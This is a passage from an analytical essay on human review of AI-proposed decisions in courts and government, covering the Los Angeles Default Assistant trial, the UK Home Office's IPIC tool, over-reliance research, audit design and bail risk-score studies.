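With *B* at 30 and *W* at 10, the reviewer rejects any proposal she thinks is more than 25% likely to be wrong, provided that accepting and rejecting take equal time. If rejecting takes six minutes longer, the threshold rises to 40%. A reviewer who sees a one-in-three chance that Alder sued too late would therefore reject the proposal when the two answers take equal time, but accept it when rejecting takes six minutes longer.

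The best-known rule requiring judges to explain why they reject an AI recommendation comes from China. In 2022 Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that AI had a role in every verdict there, and that judges who rejected its recommendation had to explain why in writing. His source was a paper by officials and engineers, including the director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre.

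The English text of that paper, *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022), contains no requirement that judges consult the software or justify ignoring it. It describes software that reaches the desktop of every judge in the country, recommends legal provisions and similar cases, helps to write documents and looks for errors in them. The newspaper also loosely credited AI with cutting judges' workload by more than a third, while Xu and colleagues claim a reduction of more than 30% in clerical work.

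Courts at each level pay for and manage their own systems, and the Supreme People's Court tries to connect them and spread those that work well. Xu and colleagues don't describe a single national screen for accepting or rejecting recommendations. Some courts may well require written reasons for a rejection, but the paper doesn't show that a nationwide rule exists.

The newspaper report may have been based on a different duty. Since 2020, Chinese judges have had to search for similar earlier cases when they decide certain kinds of claim, and since 2011 the Supreme People's Court has published guiding cases that all courts must consult and follow. A judge who searches with software could be said to consult AI, but the earlier case binds her, not the software. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) apply nationwide,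 but the court issued them in December, after the newspaper report. The Blavatnik School of Government finds no Chinese legislation specifically on AI in criminal cases.

Like written reasons, alerts that a decision deviates from the expected outcome may put pressure on judges. A commentary on the University of Cologne's blog claims that such alerts discourage Chinese judges from nuanced reasoning, and that the judges start from the recommended outcome and look for precedents to justify it. The commentary is an argument rather than a study. An alert could also help a judge who has overlooked a precedent, provided that dismissing the alert is as easy as following it.

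### The Home Office's immigration tool

A British tool provides better evidence of unequal effort, although it serves administrative officials, not courts. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which immigration action an official should consider next. IPIC follows rules that staff wrote and does not learn from data. The official accepts or rejects each recommendation.

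Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis by a campaign group that obtained internal documents, reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International argues that heavy caseloads and this difference in effort push officials towards accepting. In a later complaint from Privacy International, lawyers for migrants report that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons.

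The UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in its *Decision notice* (2024) on whether the Home Office could withhold parts of the documents. The ministry told the regulator that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation has no effect until an official enters the action in another system. That second step gives the official another chance to notice a mistake, though it may be routine typing by then.

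The two sides also disagree about what the tool affects. Privacy International found references in the training materials to bail conditions and deportations. The Home Office replied that the tool only suggests which case to work on, not whether to grant an application or bail. The ICO accepted this. If the Home Office is right, wrongly accepting a recommendation is less serious than wrongly accepting a default judgment, though it may still move the wrong person closer to enforcement action.

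Even without targets, officials have to do extra typing to explain a rejection. Asking for these explanations is still useful because developers can learn from them what the rules get wrong. Privacy International doesn't report how often officials reject recommendations, so its documents show an incentive to accept them but don't measure its effect.

A court could get the same information without making rejection harder by having the reviewer enter the decisive value and its page number whether she accepts or rejects the proposal. For Ms Ruiz's claim, she would type the date of the last payment from the statement before granting or refusing the claim. Requiring a written paragraph for every acceptance would also equalise the effort, but after a few dozen claims she would probably paste in the same paragraph each time.

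### Prose reasons and links to evidence

Reasons attached to a proposal can help a reviewer find a bad argument, but they can also persuade her to accept it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people work with an AI about as accurate as they were on tasks such as judging the tone of product reviews and answering questions from the American law-school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint results.

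Reviewers may over-rely on AI proposals partly because checking them takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI across five studies. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were and how much money they could earn. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. Most prose reasons don't make checking a proposed court decision that much easier. To check the sentence "Alder sued in time because the last payment was on 9 March 2022", the reviewer still has to find the payment in 55 pages.

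A link to the evidence reduces that work. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 people who answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as in the earlier study. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources.

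The finding supports links like those in the Default Assistant, but it doesn't show how much they would help a research attorney, because the questions were short and the participants were not reviewing legal files. A reviewer may also take the presence of a link as proof. The court can record whether she opened the link, but not whether she read the page.

The link must also lead to the right document, which in Ms Ruiz's case is not the complaint. The court could require the software to cite evidence, such as the account statement, for each fact in a proposed grant, and to label a fact "alleged" if it appears only in the complaint. The reviewer would then know that the date still needs proof.

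### Who reviews, and who must agree

A research attorney who handles debt claims every day knows where creditors put the date of last payment, but she may have stopped expecting errors in it. A newcomer is slower and may reject correct proposals because an unfamiliar form looks suspicious. Courts could give most files to specialists and a few to colleagues from other teams, who don't share the specialists' habits.

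Agudo and colleagues stress that reviewers need time, skill, and the authority and incentive to disagree. Reviewers should also know how often the system is wrong. Users of RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, don't see its track record when they confirm an assessment, although only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk reoffended. In an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, participants knew that a similar program was right 68% of the time, and they changed their predictions in only a minority of cases after seeing the program's. They had also made their own predictions first, so knowing the program's accuracy may not be the only reason they kept most of them.

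With RisCanvi, changing an assessment requires a second person's approval, but confirming it does not. This makes disagreement harder, but it can also stop bad changes. The reviewer in the first section corrects 60% of wrong proposals and wrongly changes 2% of correct ones, which adds 110 correct decisions per 10,000 claims if the system is 95% accurate. If a second person blocks 80% of her wrongful changes and mistakenly blocks 10% of her good ones, the share of wrong proposals corrected falls to 54%, the share of correct proposals wrongly changed falls to 0.4%, and the gain rises to 232 correct decisions.

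But if she drops half of her objections because she would have to persuade a colleague, the gain falls to 116, hardly more than with no second person. A court that wants the benefit should have the software pass on her objection automatically, so she doesn't have to arrange a meeting. For default judgments, it could also require a second person for grants where the documents conflict, since a wrong grant usually does more harm than a wrong refusal.

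### Auditing what reviewers accept

A court that checks only rejected proposals will miss the errors its reviewers accepted. To find such errors, it can have another person decide a random sample of the accepted cases afresh, from the files and without seeing the outcome.

In the same example, the reviewer accepts 9,510 of 10,000 proposals, of which 200, or 2.1%, are wrong. An auditor who decides 200 accepted claims should find about four errors. This takes 67 hours at 20 minutes per file, and the result is imprecise. Four errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. Even if the auditor found none, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 450 wrong decisions in 30,000 accepted claims.

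An audit of accepted proposals alone doesn't show what share of errors the reviewer catches. If 2.1% of accepted proposals are wrong, she may have caught 60% of the errors made by a system that is 95% accurate, or accepted everything from one that is 97.9% accurate. To tell the difference, the auditor must also count how many rejected proposals were actually wrong, then estimate the catch rate from both groups.

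According to the ICO's notice, the Home Office told the person who requested the documents that it checks all of IPIC's data and rules once a year, using a random sample from each. This can reveal a faulty rule, but it is not a check on whether officials were right to accept individual recommendations.

### Planted errors

A court can measure the catch rate more directly by inserting proposals that it knows to be wrong. It needs about 90 such proposals to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points. If it relied on natural errors instead, and one proposal in twenty was wrong, an auditor would have to decide about 1,800 randomly drawn claims to find 90 errors. At 20 minutes per claim, that would take 600 hours.

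Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. Airports use a similar method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and then shows the screener a notice that the image was a test. These tests delay passengers only briefly, if at all.

The damage can be much greater in a live court case. If a court changed the date in a real proposal against Ms Ruiz to test the reviewer, and the reviewer missed the change, a judge might sign a decision containing an error that the court itself introduced. Even if the court stopped the judgment in time, the false proposal might remain in Ms Ruiz's file, and the test would have delayed her case for a purpose that has nothing to do with her.

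A safer way to test reviewers is to plant errors in invented files, or in copies of closed files with the names changed, and add these files to the reviewers' ordinary queue. The software must stop the test files from reaching a judge or entering the case register. Reviewers should know that test files exist, but not which ones they are. If the court uses the results to punish individual reviewers, they will spend their effort on spotting the tests.

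The planted errors must resemble the system's real ones. If most are obvious, such as a balance with an extra zero, the measured catch rate will be higher than the rate for real errors. Some planted errors should be proposals to refuse valid claims. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to check only proposed grants.

Greater suspicion can also lead reviewers to override correct proposals. If the system is right 95% of the time, one extra percentage point on the catch rate corrects five more decisions in 10,000, while one extra point on the wrongful override rate spoils 95. The tests therefore reduce errors overall only if they raise the catch rate by more than 19 points for every point they add to the wrongful override rate. A court can check this by including invented files with correct proposals.

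### Two screens for Ms Ruiz

The table describes two ways to present Alder's claim to the research attorney.

| | Weak design | Strong design |
|---|---|---|
| First view | "Grant $3,180", with every requirement ticked | The account statement, open at the list of payments, and an empty field for the last date |
| Evidence for the date | A link to the complaint | Links to the complaint and the statement |
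| One click covers | All 400 claims | One claim |
| Accepting | One click | Choose the outcome and the page that supports it |
| Rejecting | Write an explanation | Choose the outcome and the page that supports it |
| No answer for ten days | The software accepts the proposal | A colleague receives the file |
| After acceptance | No further check | An auditor decides one in twenty afresh |

On the weak screen, the attorney sees that the last payment was on 9 March 2022 and that Alder filed in June 2025. If she has doubts and follows the link, she finds the same date in the complaint. She approves the batch.

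On the strong screen, she finds the last payment in the statement and types 9 March 2021. She chooses to refuse the claim because more than four years had passed since that payment. The software then shows her the proposal to grant it for the first time, with the date from the complaint next to the one she typed. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that she may now start to doubt herself, so the software keeps her answer and sends the disagreement to a second attorney with both pages open. If that attorney confirms the error, staff compare the same two dates in Alder's other 399 claims.

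This works because the screen opens the right page. If the software couldn't find the statement, the screen should display a notice that the attorney has to search for it herself. She would also need similar fields for the other requirements, such as the chain of title and the charge-off balance. Checking seven requirements at 30 seconds each would take three and a half minutes, almost as long as the four minutes she now has for the file.

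If 20 of Alder's 400 claims were wrong and the attorney accepted those 20, the audit would have a 64% chance of picking at least one of them. With the weak screen, the court would learn of an error only if a defendant came forward.

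## A controlled test of AI-assisted default-judgment review

Worledge and colleagues tested a review screen on real files from the Los Angeles court, in debt cases like Alder's. The team, most of them at Stanford, first audited judgments the court had already granted. They then built the Default Assistant, software that proposes an answer to each legal question a reviewer has to settle. They compared law students who used it with others who did not.

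### Errors in granted judgments

In 4% of the 188 granted default judgments in the audit, a defect such as a late claim or the lack of a valid sworn declaration should have barred the judgment altogether. In 10%, the amounts were inconsistent and the court should have awarded less. In 32%, the claimant should have had to amend its papers before judgment.

California law is stricter than these categories suggest. If a debt buyer has not met the statutory requirements, "the court shall not enter a default judgment", according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The Judicial Council of California (2017), the policy-making body of the state's courts, reads the law the same way and notes that it took effect in January 2014. So the court should not yet have entered many of the judgments in the 32% either. Alder could still fix a missing address by amending its complaint, but no amendment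 can make a late claim timely.

The audit of granted judgments excludes requests the court refused, so the team also examined 92 cases sampled because the claimant had requested a default judgment. Six of the 92 had barring defects, and the court rejected none of the 92 on any ground the audit covered. Six is a small sample, and a court that caught nearly 40% of such defects would still miss all six about one time in twenty.

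Some of these misses may reflect what the staff were told to look for. According to an earlier draft of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the cases date from 2023 and 2024, but the audit's checklist follows the requirements that the court reviewed as of September 2025. The statute was already in force then, but the attorneys had no standard checklist.

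If the 4% held for all 30,000 requests a year, the court would grant about 1,200 judgments a year that the law bars. The sample is compatible with a range of roughly 600 to 2,400. The problem probably extends beyond Los Angeles. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) cites research from California, Connecticut and Minnesota suggesting that courts there may not be examining the required documents thoroughly.

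The study gives less support to an older criticism, that debt buyers sue without enough documentation. *Debt collectors too often lack sufficient documentation to prove ownership of debt*, a report from the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, found that 61% of cases lacked the minimum documents when the debt buyer filed suit. In the files that the students later reviewed, the contract or statement and the sworn declaration were always in order. Claimants may add documents before they request judgment, or their paperwork may have improved. Most of the defects were in dates, addresses and amounts, and a reviewer can find such defects only by reading the documents.

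### The hours that review takes

At four minutes each, 30,000 requests a year take 2,000 hours, a little more than one full-time job. Worledge and colleagues estimated the four minutes by dividing the attorney hours set aside for this work by the number of requests, so the 2,000 hours are roughly the staff time the court already has.

Law students established the correct answers for the study using written guidelines, and took an average of 14.1 minutes per file. At that pace, reviewing the same 30,000 requests once would take 7,050 hours, or almost four full-time jobs. The study had three students annotate each file and used the majority answer, which would take 21,150 hours for all the requests.

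Even at 14 minutes per file, the annotators often disagreed. In the draft's 200 files, agreement on the debtor's address was 96%, but agreement on the date of last payment and the time limit was only 85%. Some of that agreement is due to chance, since most files have no defect and two people who usually answer "satisfied" will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

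Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. For the date of last payment, κ was 0.56, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 66% agreement.

If two annotators disagree on 15% of files and make independent mistakes at the same rate, each is wrong on about 8%, and a majority vote of three would be wrong on about 2%. The real figure is probably higher, because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same confusing files. The answers the study treats as correct are therefore good but not perfect, and they are least certain on the question that decides Ms Ruiz's case.

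### How the Default Assistant reads a file

Many of the files are scans, so the Default Assistant starts with text recognition. The team chose a Microsoft product that preserves tables and headings, so a payment date stays in the right row. The software then splits the file at page boundaries and converts each page into a vector.

For each legal question, the assistant searches these vectors and retrieves the four or ten most relevant pages. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, copies the quotes and tables needed to answer the question. Because language models sometimes invent quotes, an ordinary program searches the original file for each quote. The program allows small differences in the text, replaces the model's version with the document's exact words, and discards any quote it can't find. The model then uses the remaining quotes to write a short explanation and a recommendation of "satisfied"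 or "not satisfied". The reviewer can click on a quote to open the page it came from.

The court's requirements fall under seven headings, and the assistant divides most into smaller questions. For the date of last payment, the questions are whether the complaint states a date, whether evidence in a sworn declaration supports that date, and whether Alder sued within four years of it. If any answer is no, the requirement is not met.

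The complaint in Ms Ruiz's file states a date with the wrong year, and the assistant correctly answers the first question by quoting it. The second question should lead the assistant to the account statement. If it retrieves that page, it finds March 2021 and flags the claim. If it doesn't, and someone at Alder also typed the wrong year in the declaration, the model will quote the declaration, the program will confirm that the quote is genuine, and the assistant will recommend accepting a late claim. Worledge and colleagues report that the software rarely failed to retrieve the relevant pages in the 20 files they used to develop it.

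The team also tested whether the defendant's name affected the recommendations. In 155 files, they replaced the name throughout with names common among men and women of four racial groups. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. This is reassuring about the software, but the test covered only names, and an address can also suggest a defendant's race. The test also did not include the human reviewers.

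### Sixty-six students and twelve files each

Sixty-six law students took part in a four-hour session that began with 80 minutes of training, which a research attorney who specialises in default judgments had helped to design. The team then randomly assigned the students to two groups in separate rooms. Both groups got the files and a checklist of the requirements, and one also saw the assistant's recommendations. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of ten minutes for each.

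The comparison uses 204 reviews in each group, or 408 in total. Sixty-six students with 12 cases each would produce 792 reviews, about twice as many, and the description of the design doesn't explain the difference.

The screen had some features of a strong review step. Students handled one case at a time, the screen linked to the evidence, and "satisfied" took as many clicks as "not satisfied". But the recommendation appeared beside each question before the student answered, so students could anchor on it.

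On average, unaided students judged 88.4% of the requirements correctly and assisted students 93.7%. Assisted students were also 25.9% faster, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement. At that rate, a file with seven requirements takes about 4.3 minutes instead of 5.8, which is almost the pace the attorneys have to keep. The assisted students' confidence rose by only about two points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

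The gain in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0001). But reviews by the same student are not fully independent, and if the statistical test treated them as independent, the result is somewhat less certain than the *p*-value implies.

Pew has publicised larger effects, reporting that AI support can cut errors by 53% and time by 33%. Those figures match the draft's best results for single requirements. Averaged over all seven requirements, the draft's results work out at about 41% fewer errors and 26% less time. In the later version, which has slightly fewer files, the reduction in errors is about 45%. Pew's figures therefore overstate the average effect, though it is still large.

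### Most of the gain was in false alarms

A reviewer can err on a requirement by missing a real defect or by rejecting papers that are in order. The published rates are enough to calculate how many of each mistake the students made.

| Requirement | Real defects | Missed, unaided | Missed, assisted | False alarms, unaided | False alarms, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 32 | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
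| Debtor's address | 19 | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 22 | 14 | 145 | 77 |

Assisted students made 76 fewer mistakes, including 68 fewer false alarms. In the trial, the assistant mainly stopped students from rejecting valid papers, which helps claimants and saves everyone a second round of filing. It helped students catch only eight more defects, six of which were requests for more money than the complaint had asked for.

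The Los Angeles court has the opposite problem, since it rejected none of the 92 requests. An attorney who rejects almost nothing raises few false alarms, so a gain in accuracy at the court would have to come mostly from catching more defects. That gain could be large, but the students' 5.3-point gain is not a good estimate of it.

Average accuracy also doesn't show one of the most useful effects. When students checked whether the request for judgment matched the complaint, they caught six more defects but raised five more false alarms, so accuracy rose by less than one point. This trade-off is good for defendants, because a false alarm about the amount only means that the claimant has to clarify it.

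The evidence on barring defects is thin, because only 11 reviews involved one. Unaided students caught eight and assisted students caught nine, a difference too small to show much about whether the assistant helps with the most serious errors. False alarms are easier to measure. Unaided students wrongly found a barring defect in about 18% of the files without one, and assisted students did so in about 9%.

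If attorneys performed at the assisted students' rates and 4% of 30,000 annual requests had defects that bar judgment, they would stop roughly 1,000 bad claims and about 2,600 good ones a year. Experienced attorneys would presumably raise fewer false alarms. Even if they did not, a second attorney could recheck all 3,600 files in 240 hours at four minutes each.

### What the students added to the software

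The comparison between the two groups shows the value of giving a person the assistant. Measuring the value of having a person check the assistant requires a different comparison, between the assisted students and the software alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Requirement | Unaided students | Assistant alone | Assisted students | Assisted students minus assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
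| Last payment and time limit | 78 | 87 | 88 | +1 |
| Charge-off balance | 86 | 94 | 95 | +1 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 | +3 |
| Chain of title | 88 | 92 | 93 | +1 |
| Agreement to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 | +2 |
| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 | +1 |
| Request matches complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 | −2 |
| Average | 88.4 | 92.7 | 93.7 | +1.0 |

The assistant alone beat the unaided students on all seven requirements. The assisted students beat the assistant alone on six, but by only about one percentage point on average, a difference Worledge and colleagues do not find statistically significant. On the remaining requirement, they did slightly worse than the assistant alone.

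One point is a small gain for four minutes of a person's time, but it is the net result of larger changes in both directions. Each group made 1,428 decisions. On the same questions, the assistant alone was wrong about 106 times and the assisted students 91 times. The students corrected more than half of the wrong recommendations. If they corrected 60, for example, they must also have replaced about 45 correct recommendations with wrong answers, a wrongful override rate of 3.4%.

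So the reviewers took an active role, but they changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Training could reduce these errors by showing reviewers which forms look irregular but are valid. If the same students had overridden only 1% of correct recommendations, their review would have added about three points.

The results don't split the assistant's mistakes into missed defects and false alarms, so we can't tell whether the students' corrections mostly protected people like Ms Ruiz or companies like Alder.

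### When the assistant was wrong

Because unaided students reviewed the same files, the trial can detect over-reliance. Worledge and colleagues counted how many questions each group answered correctly when the software's recommendation was wrong. Assisted students caught most of the mistakes, but across the requirements they tended to get slightly fewer of these questions right than unaided students did. On a few questions, the wrong recommendation led an assisted student to miss an answer they would probably have got right alone.

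Assisted students did better than the unaided group on questions where the recommendation was correct, and this gain exceeded the loss from over-reliance by 76 decisions. Reviewers can therefore over-rely on software and still be more accurate with it than without it. A court might withdraw a helpful tool if it looked only at over-reliance, or never examine the files where the tool did harm if it looked only at average accuracy.

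The linked quotes may be one reason over-reliance stayed limited, as earlier experiments on explanations would suggest, but the trial had no comparison group that received recommendations without links. The time savings fit this interpretation. Students saved 30% or more on the date of last payment, the balance, the address and the sworn declaration, where the hard part is finding the right page. They saved only 7% on the agreement to the debt, which is usually in one obvious place.

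Chain of title is harder to check with quotes. Both groups missed three of the six defects. In Ms Ruiz's file, the seller in each sale document must be the buyer in the previous one. Genuine quotes from every document in the file can look convincing even if the document for one sale is missing, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the sequence to notice the gap. A diagram of the sales with an empty box for the missing document would probably help more than another highlighted sentence.

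### Students instead of research attorneys

Law students differ from the people who would use the assistant. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that experiments plausibly tell us about real courts only if they are fairly realistic, and in particular if they use real judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 31 American federal judges and 91 law students. Sympathy for a party was strongly associated with the judges' decisions and the law was not, while the reverse was true for the students.

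This objection is weaker for default judgments than for most legal experiments. The Los Angeles court is considering giving the work to clerks, a job that many law students take after graduating, and the questions are mostly about what a document contains. But the students rejected many more requests than the court did. That may partly reflect inexperience, and research attorneys might raise fewer false alarms but also miss more real defects.

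The ten-minute limit gave students more than twice the attorneys' average time. Worledge and colleagues think this may have helped the unaided students most, so the assistant would make a bigger difference to the number of defects caught under a shorter limit. That is plausible, but hurried reviewers could also skip the links to save time, which would increase over-reliance. With a four-minute limit, the assistant would save no time if both groups used all of it.

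If a student had not answered a question after ten minutes, the software also marked it as satisfied. Average times were well below the limit, so this probably affected few answers, but a court with a four-minute limit would need a different rule.

Both groups had the checklist, so the trial is a fair test of the recommendations but doesn't measure how much a checklist would help a court that has none. The students who had only the checklist and about six minutes per file caught eight of 11 barring defects, whereas the court had caught none of six. The people and files were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the possible improvement may not require AI. A trial at the court should include a group of attorneys who get the checklist but no recommendations, so that any improvement from the checklist isn't attributed to the software.

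### What a better model would change

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and considerably stronger models have since replaced it. A newer model would probably misread fewer tables and might reconstruct a chain of title more reliably. It could also read the whole file at once, removing the risk that the software fails to retrieve the decisive page. The figures for the assistant alone therefore likely underestimate what a court could get today.

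But by the formula in the first section, reviewers who corrected 57% of the errors and overrode 3.4% of the correct recommendations would lower accuracy once the assistant was right more than about 94% of the time. It was already right 92.7% of the time. At 98%, the same reviewers would lower accuracy by about two percentage points. If they trusted a better system more, they might override fewer correct recommendations but also miss more errors.

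Some errors would remain however much the model improved. Software cannot find the correct date if every document in the file contains the wrong one, or determine from the file whether a process server who swore that he delivered the papers to Ms Ruiz actually did. The law also leaves room for disagreement. Worledge and colleagues mention that several judges at the court were considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of second-hand statements as evidence. This would make some satisfactory declarations defective, and people would have to decide on the change before anyone could build it into the software.

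### From simulation to the court

Stanford's Rhode Center, which studies the legal profession and access to justice, says the assistant is meant to "augment, not replace" human review. Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice* reports that the team is now piloting it. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that a new grant provides up to three years of support for testing this and other tools in real courts. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court. Four hours were too short to show whether people stop checking a tool that is usually right, or learn where it tends to fail.

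The types of defect may also change if claimants use similar software. Schwartz (2026), in *Can AI reduce the work it creates?*, a California judge's newspaper column, suggests that lawyers could use such software to check their default papers before filing them. That could prevent many of the errors that now require amendments. The software would also have shown Alder that its two dates conflicted, and an honest company would then have dropped the claim. The court would receive fewer defective requests, but a larger share of the remaining defects would be ones the software misses. Attorneys might then catch a smaller share of defects, even if they worked just as carefully.

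The court study will need many more barring defects than the trial had. The students' results suggest that the assistant raises the share of these defects caught from 73% to 82%. To show an improvement of that size reliably, the study would need about 330 barring defects in each group. If 4% of requests have one, that means about 16,500 files in total. The court receives enough requests in a year, but establishing the right answers would take almost 3,900 hours at the annotators' pace. A study that planted errors in invented files would need far fewer.

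## How often reviewers depart from a proposal

Few courts have the resources to establish the right answer in 16,500 files, but they can easily count accepted proposals because the software can record every click. A court can use the count to argue that its software works, since reviewers accept most proposals, or that people are still in charge, since they reject some, but neither argument shows whether a reviewer opened the file.

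### One agreement rate, three reviewers

A reviewer agrees with a proposal in two situations. Either the proposal is correct and she leaves it alone, which happens in a share *a*(1 − *f*) of all claims, or it is wrong and she misses the error, which happens in a share (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). Here *a* is again the accuracy of the proposals, *c* the catch rate and *f* the wrongful override rate. Therefore:

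agreement = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

A reviewer who approves every proposal without reading it has *c* = 0 and *f* = 0, so she agrees 100% of the time. A perfect reviewer, with *c* = 1 and *f* = 0, agrees as often as the proposals are correct. If 95% of proposals are correct, the two reviewers' agreement rates differ by five percentage points. If 99% are correct, they differ by one point. At 99%, the perfect reviewer would find nothing to change in 37% of 100-claim batches.

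Rates between these extremes are no easier to interpret. The table shows three reviewers who each receive 10,000 proposals, 500 of them wrong, and change 300.

| | Changes only wrong proposals | Half her changes are right | Changes proposals at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals corrected | 300 | 150 | 15 |
| Correct proposals spoiled | 0 | 150 | 285 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 30% | 3% |
| Wrongful override rate | 0% | 1.6% | 3% |
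| Correct decisions after review | 98% | 95% | 92.3% |
| Agreement rate | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The agreement rate limits how much review can change accuracy. If a claim can only be granted or refused, every departure from a proposal either corrects a wrong proposal or replaces a correct one with an error. A reviewer who departs from 3% of proposals can therefore raise or lower accuracy by at most three percentage points.

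The limit becomes more useful once an audit has established how many proposals are wrong. If 5% are wrong and reviewers accept 99%, they catch at most one error in five, even if every departure is a correction.

### Time and reversals

Courts can measure the catch rate directly with audits and planted errors. They also have two cheaper sources of evidence, which can reveal bad review but not confirm good review.

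One sign of whether a reviewer has read a file is the time she spends on it. A reviewer who accepts a 55-page file after 15 seconds has not read it, while one who takes five minutes may have read it or may have been doing something else. Comparing her times across files is more informative. A file whose documents contradict the proposal ought to take longer, because a reviewer who notices a conflicting date will stop to work out which date is right. If she spends 40 seconds on these files and 40 seconds on files that support the proposal, she is probably missing the contradictions.

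The other is later reversals, which suggest that the reviewer missed something. But an absence of reversals means little after a default judgment. Ms Ruiz may learn of hers only when her employer starts withholding wages, and she would then have to ask the court to set it aside. If 20 people have wrongly lost in this way and each has an independent 5% chance of getting the judgment reversed, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 judgments will be reversed.

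### Bail decisions in Dane County

Even an exact agreement rate doesn't show how much of the agreement the software caused, since two people working separately would also agree on most easy cases. To measure the software's effect, a court has to hide some of the proposals from reviewers. Researchers have done this with risk scores for bail decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. Criminal risk scores are very different from proposed decisions on debt claims, but researchers have studied judges' responses to them in unusual detail.

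Soon after an arrest, a judge in Dane County decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula then combines the scores with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends one of the two options.

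Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from a trial that randomly determined whether the judge received the assessment. The software produced a recommendation in every case, so the researchers could compare it with the judge's decision even when the judge hadn't seen it. The percentages below are calculated from their published counts.

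| | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Matched when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Matched when it recommended a signature bond | 85% | 89% |
| Judge demanded cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who saw the tool's recommendation agreed with it in 75.5% of cases, but nearly 70% of decisions would have matched it anyway. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. Judges still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

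To assess whether decisions improved, the study counts a decision as correct if the judge demands cash bail from someone who would otherwise miss court or commit a crime, and gives everyone else a signature bond. But nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes they can see.

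Random assignment gets around part of it. Let *m* be the share of all cases in which the judge gives a signature bond and the person then misbehaves, and *b* the share in which the judge gives one and the person behaves well. Both are observable. Let *g* be the share of all people who would behave well on a signature bond, which is unknown. Everyone in *g* who is not in *b* got cash bail unnecessarily, so:

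error rate = *m* + (*g* − *b*)

Because the cases were divided at random, *g* should be the same in both groups. It therefore cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's, so they can estimate the difference without knowing either rate.

They found no significant improvement. Following the PSA in every case would have produced worse decisions than the judges made, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on criminal risk scores, reports that an earlier analysis of slightly older data from the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found no clear benefit.

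If the recommendations changed about 6% of decisions, they could have raised or lowered accuracy by about six percentage points at most, and a trial of this size could easily miss a change of one or two points. Still, seeing advice that was worse than their own judgment did not measurably harm the judges' decisions.

*Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah, to compare judges alone, judges with the tool and the tool alone. The researchers also have all the information that was available to the judges, which helps them tell whether a judge departed from a recommendation because of something in the file or for no visible reason.

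### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The state did not assign the scores at random, so researchers had to rely on observational data. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the tool but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

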